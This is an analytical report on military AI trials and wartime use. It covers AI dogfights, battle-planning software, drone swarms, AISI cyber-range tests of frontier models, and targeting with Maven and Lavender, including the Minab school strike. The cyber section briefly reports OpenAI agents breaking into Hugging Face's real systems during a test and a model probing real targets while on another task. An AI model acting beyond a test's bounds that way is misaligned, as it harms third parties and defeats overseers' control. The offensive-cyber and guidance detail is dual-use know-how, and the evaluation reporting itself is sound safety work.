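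AFRL's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights, but went from installing the AI to dogfighting a human pilot in less than a year. The safety pilots could switch the AI off but never had to, according to AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight*.

Because the Pentagon did not announce who won, the flights are weak evidence that AI fights better than a pilot, though they are good evidence that it can manoeuvre hard near another aircraft without endangering it. The fights were also one-on-one, over a test range and without live missiles. Air forces expect to do much of their fighting at long range, but in the 2022 flights the AI had faced only simulated opponents at that distance.

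Officials told Defense News (2024) that lessons from the dogfight trials would help the Air Force build uncrewed aircraft that fly beside crewed fighters such as the F-35 and carry out strikes and reconnaissance. Winning dogfights was a secondary aim. Two American prototypes of these "drone wingmen", General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, first flew in August and October 2025. A first flight mainly tests the airframe and its controls. It is much harder to test whether a wingman will do something useful when the pilot it accompanies is busy and the plan has failed. Breaking Defense's *What to expect from military AI in 2030* reports that American forces still have much work to do in deciding how to use such aircraft and testing whether they help.

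### Battle planning

The US Air Force has run a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) that compare software with its own battle managers, the staff who decide which aircraft, ships or other units should deal with which problem. After the first experiment, in Las Vegas, an Air Force colonel said that machine support could dramatically reduce decision time and improve decisions (Henley, 2025, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*).

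In the second experiment, software made recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as teams without it, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A commander who spent ten seconds on each would need fifty minutes to review the options for a single problem, so the extra options are of little use unless the software also ranks them well.

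The Air Force said that the software was about as accurate as people after only two weeks of development. It also said that, in one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. That change was identified after the test, so in a battle the staff would have been using a tool that gave invalid recommendations 30% of the time. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts the enthusiastic press release with a more measured assessment at a conference a few days later.

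In the third experiment, DASH-3, the tools had to draft whole courses of action, plans that set out a sequence of steps and take account of risk, fuel, time, routes and the mix of forces. ClearanceJobs (2026) reports that six teams from industry and one from the Air Force took part, alongside partners from Canada and Britain. The results in the U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* look lopsided:

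| | Time to produce a plan | Plans that were viable and tactically valid |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Under one minute | 97% for the best tool |
| People | About 19 minutes | 48% |

The colonel in charge said his team had observed no hallucinations (confident statements with no basis in fact). Breaking Defense (2026) calls this a stark contrast with other recent Air Force tests, in which planning software made subtle errors.

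The speed advantage is probably real, because a computer can check fuel and routes far faster than a person with a map. The quality advantage is less certain. It rests on comparing the best tool's 97% with 48% for people in general, and the best of several teams will usually look better than a typical one. The human figure is also strikingly low. If professional battle managers do produce unworkable plans half the time, colleagues presumably catch many of the faults when they review the plans. It would also help to know whether the judges could tell which plans came from software.

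No enemy ever tested these plans, either. A plan can be valid, meaning that the aircraft have enough fuel and arrive on time, and still fail because the enemy moved its missiles overnight. John Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who worked on the Pentagon's early AI effort Project Maven, argues in *Reimagining Military C2 in the Age of AI* that AI in command is an advantage only if outcomes are significantly better than they would have been without it. DASH measured how quickly software wrote plans and how sound they looked, but not whether they improved outcomes.

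### Drone swarms

In a military swarm, drones exchange information and adjust to each other. If ten drones are searching a wood and the enemy shoots one down, the other nine should divide up its share of the wood without an operator's help. The thousands of drones in a stadium light show are not a swarm in this sense, because each follows a route that a programmer wrote beforehand, and no other drone fills the gap if one fails. Organisers of a demonstration could test for swarming by removing a drone halfway through, and outsiders would learn more from this than from the number of drones in the air.

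Many so-called swarms fall between the two. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, describes current technology as "single operator, multi-platform", meaning one person directs several drones that fly themselves. It says live-fire trials have demonstrated swarms "to an extent", though nobody has used them on a meaningful scale in Ukraine.

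The American armed forces had demonstrated coordination between drones a decade earlier, in October 2016, when jets released 103 small drones over China Lake in California. GovConWire reports that the drones made collective decisions, adapted their formation and "healed" it when there was a gap. They carried no weapons, so the test left out the hardest part of an attack, which is finding the right target and hitting it.

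The largest recent claim comes from China, where state television showed a test by the military's National University of Defence Technology in January 2026 and said that one soldier could control more than 200 drones, according to Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026). This control must be fairly loose. A soldier who looked at each drone's video for three seconds would need ten minutes to see them all once, so he could set the task and call it off, but he could hardly approve 200 separate attacks. DroneXL (2026) points out that a single institution ran the whole project, so it didn't have to get drones from different manufacturers to work together, a problem the Pentagon has not solved either.

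Two months later, Chinese media showed a system called Atlas, which lets one operator direct up to 96 drones. EurAsian Times (2026) reports that the testers set up three very similar targets on a range, and that the swarm carried out coordinated reconnaissance of them. This is a better test than one obvious truck in an open field, but it is still easier than a village full of vehicles, some under nets and some decoys.

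American trials with live warheads have been much smaller. On 13 January 2026, at Camp Blanding in Florida, one operator used three armed drones to hit three separate targets at the same time, according to Auterion, which supplied the software and called the strike a global first (Inside Unmanned Systems, *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test*). An official told DefenseScoop (2026) that senior commanders might one day direct hundreds of drones or more, but that this was an open question troops would have to settle in field tests with explosives rather than in presentations.

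In mid-2026, Australian, American and British soldiers programmed drones themselves in a trial on Salisbury Plain, a British Army training area. The drones flew to an area, divided it up and picked out targets among the trees. This may be the trial closest to a soldier's work. The Australian Department of Defence (2026) quotes a lance corporal who called the software "pretty simple". If ordinary soldiers can set up a coordinated search, that may matter more than adding another hundred drones to a demonstration run by specialists.

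These trials don't steadily increase in size. The largest reported drone numbers come from Chinese state media, and outsiders can't check them. The best-documented live attack involved three drones. Nobody has publicly shown hundreds of armed drones coordinating against an opponent who shoots, hides and jams.

### Attacks on computer networks

The best-documented trials of the four kinds are civilian. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how far advanced AI models can get in taking over simulated company networks without human help. It builds these networks itself and calls them cyber ranges. The models are general-purpose, but a military cyber unit would want much the same skills.

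One cyber range, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. The model completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The newer version also finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on the systems that run industrial equipment.

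By the middle of the year, the first range had become too easy to distinguish between the best models. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed it on average. AISI had spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI expected that no model released in 2026 would solve it, but on 1 December it announced that two models had solved it.

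| Result published | Model | Range | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
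| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the eleven runds for GPT-6 Astra exclude one that an unrelated technical fault cut short. With only ten attempts each, the rise from three completions to six between April and May could easily be luck, but the rise from none to all on Zero Energy could not. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A typical run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

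AISI is unusually frank about what the December test omitted. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the fullest list:

- OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were off.
- The network had automated protection, but no team of people or AI systems responded to the intrusion.
- One important Windows defence was off, and the software lacked the latest security updates.
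- A configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.
- The network was small, with no real users and none of the old systems that accumulate in a real organisation.

Some of these omissions probably matter less than they seem to. A state that ran its own model would not need to get past a company's safeguards. Leaving out old systems may even have made the test harder, since they are often the weakest. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) noted that the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The NCSC also said the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

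An armed force that no leading AI company would supply might soon get these capabilities from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the leading closed ones, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The NCSC expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027.

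### From a trial to a war

Military AI systems face fewer difficulties on a test range than in combat. The organisers know the ground, choose targets the system has a fair chance of recognising, and can repeat a failed run. They also usually want the demonstration to succeed. In combat, an enemy tries to make the system fail and may do something the test's designers did not anticipate.

Drone swarms probably have the widest gap between trials and combat, because they depend on radio links that are easy to attack. If jamming splits ten drones into two groups that can't communicate, both groups may search the same half of a wood, or all ten drones may dive on the same tank. A swarm that works well with perfect radio links could then do worse than ten drones on preset routes. The difficulty also depends on the surroundings. Joshua Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington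 think tank, told Breaking Defense that autonomy is easiest in the air, somewhat harder at sea and very difficult on the ground, which is cluttered and keeps changing. A drone flying over a wood avoids the difficulty of moving on the ground, but it still has to recognise a target there.

An AI-flown fighter depends less on links to other aircraft, at least in a duel, and the air is relatively empty. But each flight test needs an expensive aircraft, a range and a safety pilot, so engineers can't run thousands of tests as they can in a simulator. They also need to know how the AI behaves with a damaged wing or a sensor that gives a false position. Testing such cases in the air would take a great many flights, and a mistake could kill someone.

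The step from trial to wartime use is smaller for planning software. It runs on ordinary computers, the fuel tables in an exercise can be the same as in a war, and an officer can reject a bad plan before anyone acts on it. But the quality of the information may differ. The organisers of an exercise know where every unit is, even if they hide some of this from the players, whereas wartime reports will be late, contradictory and sometimes planted by the enemy. If the software finds the best plan for a false picture of the battlefield, it may be worse than a slow officer who suspects that something is wrong.

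The gap between demonstration and real use is smallest for cyber operations. A model that breaks into a simulated network can attack a real one the same day, because it needs no factory, aircraft or ammunition and the real network may run the same commercial software. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cyber test broke into the actual systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Epoch AI, a research organisation, also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol found previously unknown vulnerabilities in real targets while working on a different test. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. "AI-assisted" can mean anything from writing a convincing fraudulent email to carrying out the whole attack, so these cases show that attackers use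 AI but not how much it helped them.

Defenders face hardly any gap, because they can use the software on their own systems. AISI had models look for faults in a staging copy of its own research platform for two weeks and fixed several real ones. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) cites a report by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, that Claude Mythos identified 271 of the vulnerabilities fixed in a single release. The centre adds that existing defences still slow AI-enabled attacks when organisations set them up properly.

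An active defender could change the results considerably. If a security team had a 5% chance of noticing and expelling an intruder at each of the 32 steps in AISI's first range, even a model that never made a mistake would finish fewer than one attempt in five (0.95 to the power of 32 is about 0.19). AISI did not penalise models for setting off alarms in that range, so its results provide little evidence of how well they can avoid detection.

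Stealth matters more to armed forces than to most criminals. A criminal gang can try many companies and rob the few it manages to break into, but a commander may need one particular air-defence network to fail at a set time, without alerting the enemy beforehand and without the damage spreading to a hospital. That network may have no internet connection and run software that no model has been trained on. The small gap therefore applies mainly to break-ins at poorly defended organisations, which would be useful for spying and disruption. No published trial has tested a model on an operation like the air-defence attack.

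## AI in targeting in Gaza and Iran

The Israeli army in Gaza and American forces in their 2026 war with Iran both used software to find and rank targets. Officers formally approved the strikes in both wars, so the software counts as decision support rather than an autonomous weapon. Critics say many of these approvals meant little because officers had too many targets and too little time for each.

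### How Maven builds a target list

The Pentagon's main targeting program is the Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to have computers search drone video for people and vehicles. Google helped at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir became the main contractor. Maven had roughly 80,000 users by 2026, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS. That figure is extrapolated from 20,000 users in May 2025, based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months.

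Suppose a missile launcher drives out of a shed. Based on the descriptions by CSIS and by Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, the process runs roughly like this:

1. Satellites, drones, radars and intercepted signals feed into a single map. In 2024, US Central Command's version drew on 179 sources of data.
2. An image-recognition model finds the launcher, draws a yellow box around it and labels it.
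3. An analyst confirms or rejects the label, and can call up what other sensors recorded at the same spot.
4. Staff narrow the candidates down to lawful targets and put them in order of priority.
5. The software ranks the aircraft or missile batteries that could attack, by distance, fuel and time to strike.
6. The request goes up the chain of command, and an officer approves or refuses it.
7. Sensors watch the strike, and staff record the damage.

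Armies took most of these steps long before Maven, but more slowly. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said staff used to work in eight or nine separate systems and move detections between them by hand. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Project Maven, recalled analysts spending 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. A good part of Maven's speed therefore probably comes from connecting databases, which doesn't require much AI.

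Image recognition has also been less reliable than its yellow boxes suggest. Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a history of Project Maven, describes an early trial in Somalia in the interview *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026). The software judged each frame of video separately, so its boxes flickered on and off, and the analysts soon stopped using it. Later, it spotted a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says the models were not adapted to snow or tanks when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, so engineers had to retrain them with new satellite pictures, sometimes overnight. Models may therefore be least reliable in the first days of a war somewhere new.

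Language models came later. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Anthropic's Claude to classified networks, and Claude has since powered Maven's language tools. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven, says such models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions, develop possible courses of action, and find patterns across thousands of detections. Manson says that in Iran the language models sped up the steps leading to a decision but did not find the targets. Much of what CSIS describes comes from Palantir's documents and demonstrations, which are better evidence of what the tools can do than of how officers used them in Iran.

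Manson found that the Maven team counted six points where people took part in the cycle leading to a strike. Software replaced people at three of these points, and people supervised it at a fourth. People still made the final decision to strike. Her reporting on this dates from 2023 and 2024, so the division of work between people and software may have changed since.

### Lavender and Gospel

Israel's two best-known targeting programs do different jobs. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures, while Lavender marks people. Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, which the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine published in April 2024. Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. According to their account:

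- Lavender learned from data on known militants and gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be one.
- In the first weeks of the war, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.
- Staff checked a sample of several hundred and found that the program was right about 90% of the time, after which the army approved its wide use.
- Officers often spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man.
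- For each junior militant, the army would accept the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians. For a senior commander, it sometimes accepted more than 100.

If the sample was representative, a 10% error rate means that Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on its list. The army did not attack everyone on the list, so this is not a count of deaths. Checking a target's sex would catch few of these errors. It would reveal that a woman was now using a militant's phone, but not that a male target was a policeman or a militant's cousin.

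The limit on civilian deaths, by contrast, was a decision by commanders rather than a software error. Even if the program had never misidentified anyone, the limit would still have allowed strikes on militants that also killed their families.

The Israeli military denied that it uses AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it may attack, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The denial contradicts the claim that software predicted who was a militant, but the two accounts may otherwise conflict less than they seem to. A database can produce a score, and officers can neglect an examination that their orders require.

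Other sources support some of this. In November 2023 the military itself described Gospel as a system for producing targets quickly. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that a machine generated 100 new targets a day in the 2021 war, whereas the army had previously produced about 50 a year in Gaza. *The New York Times* reported in December 2024 that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike.

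The 20-second reviews and the 10% error rate have weaker support. Both rest on the accounts of the six officers. *The Guardian* also published these accounts, but it got them from Abraham. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) lists Lavender and Gospel among the decision support systems that armies have adopted, but it too relies on journalists and researchers. The officers' testimony deserves weight because they had direct experience and agreed on much, but it can't show how typical 20-second reviews were across the army or how long they continued.

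### Where the American figures come from

The claim that AI transformed American targeting rests on a few widely repeated numbers, which measure different things.

About 20 people can now do targeting work that took more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to Emelia Probasco of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. She and her team studied the 18th Airborne Corps, an American army headquarters that deploys at short notice, by interviewing its members, Pentagon staff and contractors and watching an exercise in June 2023. In exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which end with units firing live rounds at practice targets, the corps had matched the performance of the 2003 targeting cell. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco date the result to 2022.

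This is good evidence that Maven saves labour. But practice targets aren't hidden among civilians, and Probasco does not compare how many wrong targets each team chose. Many of her interviewees had also helped to build the system.

The figures for daily capacity are less well supported. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) reports that image recognition raised the number of targets processed from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude raised it to 5,000. It attributes this to an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery. CSIS traces the same tenfold and fivefold gains to an anonymous official of that agency in Manson's book, and GZERO Media (2026) also takes its figures from Manson. The numbers therefore seem to come from one person. The agency also produced Maven's image-recognition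 models, so its official was hardly neutral. It is also unclear what processing a target means here. The software might have proposed 5,000 candidates, or staff might have prepared 5,000 for an officer to approve.

The figures for targets struck in Iran are official U.S. counts. The White House's *Peace Through Strength* (2026) gives more than 13,000 in 38 days, or about 342 a day. The categories it lists, such as air defences and naval targets, add up to about 7,500, leaving more than 5,000 targets unspecified. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) gives about 6,000 for the first 13 days, and the department counted more than 11,000 after 29 days. The average pace therefore fell from about 460 a day in the first 13 days to about 310 in the next 16 and about 220 in the last nine.

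Maven certainly played a part. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on it to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. But Manson told Hendrix that the pace was not necessarily due to AI. Before the war, planners had presumably already chosen many of the 1,000-odd targets of the first 24 hours. LatestLY reports that General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said more than 4,000 of the 13,000 targets emerged during the fighting. That is about 105 a day, close to what the anonymous official said the process could handle without Maven. The comparison is crude, because the average doesn't show the busiest days and the official may have been counting something else.

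The campaign struck 342 targets on an average day, about a third of the capacity attributed to image recognition alone and 7% of the 5,000 attributed to Maven with Claude. On these numbers, the campaign did not need the extra capacity from the language models on an ordinary day. The supply of aircraft, munitions and worthwhile targets probably limited the strikes more than the software did.

### How long a reviewer would have

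Suppose a hypothetical headquarters has 20 reviewers who each spend a full 12-hour shift reviewing targets, with one reviewer per target. Together they have 14,400 minutes a day.

| Targets a day | Where the number comes from | Minutes per target |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Upper limit of the official's estimate without Maven | 144 |
| 342 | Average number struck in Iran | 42 |
| 1,000 | Official's estimate with image recognition | 14.4 |
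| 5,000 | Official's estimate with language models added | 2.9 |

If two people had to review each target separately, these times would halve. At 20 seconds a target, the same 20 people could review all 37,000 names attributed to Lavender in just over ten hours.

Reviews become short when leaders want many targets ready by a deadline or measure success by the number of strikes. A large capacity does not shorten reviews by itself. At the average rate in Iran, each target could have had 42 minutes, and a commander who wanted longer reviews could have assigned more people. Probasco reports that army leaders hoped Maven would help units make 1,000 decisions an hour to choose or dismiss targets. At that rate, twenty people would have 72 seconds for each decision.

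The daily average can also understate how carefully people reviewed a strike. Staff may spend weeks studying a command bunker and then approve the strike in a minute. That could be a far more careful decision than one made after a hurried hour studying a house that nobody had looked at before. The relevant measure is the total time people spent checking the evidence, including before the war began.

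### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school and its grounds in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The strike is the best-documented case of civilian harm in which investigators have examined the role of AI-assisted targeting.

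The school stood on land that was once part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, an Iranian military force. Satellite images show that by 2017 it had its own entrances and walls separating it from the base. An image from 2018 shows painted walls and a football pitch. According to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, American analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as military. NDTV also cites a *New York Times* report that targeting staff used seven-year-old imagery that did not show the school. This is odd, since the image showing the football pitch was taken a year before that.

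The first reports on the deadly school strike in Iran blamed people and old data. In March, the Washington Post (2026) reported that the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list. The sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* were more direct in blaming people, and Just Security noted that officials thought an AI-assisted system was unlikely to have caused the mistake. By September, officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation were listing overreliance on AI among the causes, along with outdated intelligence, a rushed timetable and cuts to the teams that protect civilians.

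These accounts can be reconciled. The software does not seem to have picked the school as a target, because the site had been in the database for years. But some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, which relays a Bloomberg investigation. Maven cut work on the target lists from hours to minutes. Staff apparently took the absence of a warning as proof that a person or the software had checked the intelligence.

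The experiments with aircraft and labelled video hardly tested this form of automation bias. Participants in those experiments had a recommendation to question, whereas at Minab there may have been nothing on the screen to draw anyone's attention.

Zee News reports that Palantir said it was not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing pointed to a fault in its software. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that these had already found some anomalies. Palantir's position is consistent, but the new functions suggest that staff had been relying on a check that Maven did not perform, or performed poorly, at the time. Whoever trained the staff should have told them about this limitation.

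More time alone might not have saved the school, because studying an old image for longer would not have revealed the site's current state. Semafor points out that reviewers who did not compare current images with older ones had little reason to doubt that the site was military. A reviewer needed a recent image or the analysts' remarks from 2019, and enough time to compare either with the database. The Pentagon's civilian-harm teams exist partly to do this work, mapping where civilians live and assessing whether they are present, but nobody from those teams reviewed the site.

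The evidence is incomplete. The officials spoke anonymously, and the September articles in several outlets seem to rely on the same Bloomberg interviews, so they don't confirm each other. The Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck. By late September the Pentagon had still not published its findings, although officials said the investigation had been nearly complete for months. Without the full report, outsiders can't tell how much each cause contributed, or whether the staff who relied on Maven were the ones who could have stopped the strike.

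The legal findings depend less on the role of AI. In March, Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) called the use of outdated intelligence a failure to take all feasible precautions. In September, a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, both at Minab and in a strike that killed 22 people in Lamerd. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the mission's report is not binding, and a White House spokeswoman said the UN Human Rights Council had achieved nothing. The people who planned the attack would still have had a duty to verify the target even if the software was at fault.

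Many investigations have examined strikes that killed civilians in Gaza, but no published one appears to have traced a particular death to a Lavender score or a Gospel recommendation. The officers' testimony describes how the system worked in general and doesn't follow one mistake through its stages, as the Minab inquiry does.

### The final decision

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March 2026 that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", while AI does in seconds work that used to take hours or days. Manson notes that military leaders often promise a human in the loop, although American policy, set out in Directive 3000.09, requires only appropriate human judgment.

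Programs like Maven could plausibly improve those decisions. If analysts once spent 3% of their time on analysis, software that gathers the data could let them examine more targets and still spend longer on each. People have also told Manson that Maven could make officers more accountable, because it tags every piece of data and investigators can trace a decision back through the system. That would help an honest inquiry, though the armed forces hold the records and decide who sees them.

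Critics reply that militaries use the saved time for more strikes rather than better checks. Manson told GZERO Media that the process is now so fast that the ability to verify or cross-check is quietly eroding. Jon Bateman, a Carnegie Endowment analyst who used to work at the Pentagon, thinks AI let Israel strike in Gaza at a speed and scale that its military probably could not responsibly process.

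Cooper's statement may be true, but it doesn't answer this objection, since a person presumably approved the strike on the school too. The critics are right that a final approval is a weak safeguard if the person giving it cannot tell a good target from a bad one. But they sometimes treat speed as proof that nobody checked, and the average rate in Iran left time for fairly long reviews. The Minab evidence suggests a narrower failure, in which staff under pressure skipped a particular check because they thought the software was doing it.

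Armed forces could settle much of the argument by publishing a few numbers. Manson wants them to disclose how long they spend on each decision and how many sources they use to vet each target. They could also publish how often reviewers reject a target, although a rate near zero could mean either that the software makes very few mistakes or that reviewers approve targets without checking them. To find out which, a headquarters could add known mistakes to the queue during an exercise and count how many its reviewers catch. One of those mistakes should be a former barracks that is now a school, with the old photograph attached and a new one available on request.

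## Autonomy in weapons used in war

In Gaza and Iran, a person at least approved each target before the strike. Some other weapons have reportedly attacked targets that no person had individually selected. The evidence ranges from official inquiries to one drone maker's remarks at a press event, and the strongest is more than twenty years old.

### Missile defence and the Patriot shootings

Warships have had automatic missile defences for decades, and some tanks carry smaller systems, such as Israel's Trophy, that shoot at incoming rockets. But Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on autonomous weapons, told Luisa Rodriguez in a 2025 interview that armed forces had not widely used the automatic modes of their missile defences in war. Armed forces therefore have less experience with these modes than the age of the systems suggests.

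The best-known accidents happened during the invasion of Iraq. On 23 March 2003, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the jet as an incoming anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The battery also sent a radio query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically. When the Tornado did not answer, probably because its equipment had lost power, the Patriot crew fired.

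A British board of inquiry found several causes. The software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered types from around the world, not just the few that Iraq might have. The crew's training had concentrated on recognising threats rather than spotting false alarms. The battery also lacked its full communications equipment, so it could not easily compare its picture of the sky with anyone else's. The crew had about a minute to decide. The board thought that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

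Ten days later, another Patriot misidentified an American F/A-18 jet over Iraq as a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot.

A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, later concluded that Patriot operated largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust the software. That might suit a war with hundreds of incoming missiles, but the panel counted only nine missile attacks in Iraq and about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. A system that mistook just one in 10,000 of those flights for a missile would raise about four false alarms, nearly one for every two real attacks. The panel recommended giving operators more control, which meant changing the displays and training as well as the software.

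In the Tornado case, a person in the loop decided to fire. But nearly everything the crew knew about the target came from the machine, and the one independent check, the radio query, failed in a way that seemed to confirm the mistake. The crew were worse off than the West Point cadets, who could at least look at the aircraft.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In March 2021, a UN panel monitoring the arms embargo on Libya reported that forces allied with the government in Tripoli had used drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems" to hunt down the retreating troops of the commander Khalifa Haftar the previous year. Those systems included the Kargu-2, a small loitering munition made by the Turkish company STM, and the panel wrote that they could attack without a data link to their operator. Newspapers soon reported that a drone had killed people autonomously, perhaps for the first time.

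The report doesn't say that a Kargu-2 killed anyone or describe a particular attack in which one chose its target. The key passage mentions the Kargu-2 in the same sentence as remotely piloted drones, so a reader can't tell which weapon hit which convoy. The Kargu-2 can attack without a link to an operator, but the troops may not have used that mode that day. STM said that an operator has to approve each attack, although it had an obvious interest in saying so.

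The panel published no log from the munition, which might have shown whether the weapon attacked anyone autonomously. Without one, the panel's report is poor evidence of an autonomous attack, though it is good evidence that the weapon was in Libya.

### Jamming and the pilot's link

Drones have become far more important in Ukraine than they were in Libya. Steckler reports that Ukraine and Russia each produce millions of uncrewed systems a year. Most are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which pilots steer into the target using the view from the drone's camera. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister until the summer of 2026, claims that drones cause about 95% of Russian casualties along the front (Kramer, *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*, 2026).

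An ordinary FPV drone sends video to its pilot and receives commands by radio. Jammers drown out these signals. The link is usually weakest at the end of the flight, when the drone is farthest from its pilot, closest to the enemy's jammers and low enough for trees and hills to block the signal. A pilot may therefore find a truck, begin the dive and lose the picture a few seconds before impact.

Terminal guidance fills those seconds. A simple version works like this:

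1. The pilot finds a target and marks it on the screen.
2. The software stores what that part of the picture looks like.
3. In each new frame, it searches near the target's last position for the closest match.
4. It measures how far the match is from the middle of the picture and steers to bring it back there.
5. It repeats the last two steps until impact, whether or not the radio link still works.

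The software can follow any patch of the picture that stands out, without identifying the object. In a demonstration described by the NZ Herald, a drone locked on to the man who runs a Ukrainian drone company and followed him as he rode away on a motorcycle. More advanced modules also recognise types of object, which helps them find a vehicle again after it passes behind a tree but gives them more chances to pick up a different vehicle instead.

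The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reports that Russia began using machine vision with its Lancet-3 munition in the second half of 2023. By late 2026, both sides routinely used last-stretch guidance, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. Ukraine also uses it against other drones. RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* (2026) describes an interceptor that can fly by itself to a Shahed, a long-range Russian attack drone, after an operator locks on to it, despite jamming or bad weather.

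### The fibre-optic alternative

An army can also avoid jamming by replacing a drone's radio link with a cable. A fibre-optic drone carries a reel of thin glass fibre, which unwinds behind it as it flies. Video and commands travel through the fibre, where jammers can't reach them, and hills don't block the signal when the drone drops low. Russia was first to use these drones on a large scale, while Ukraine put more effort into onboard AI.

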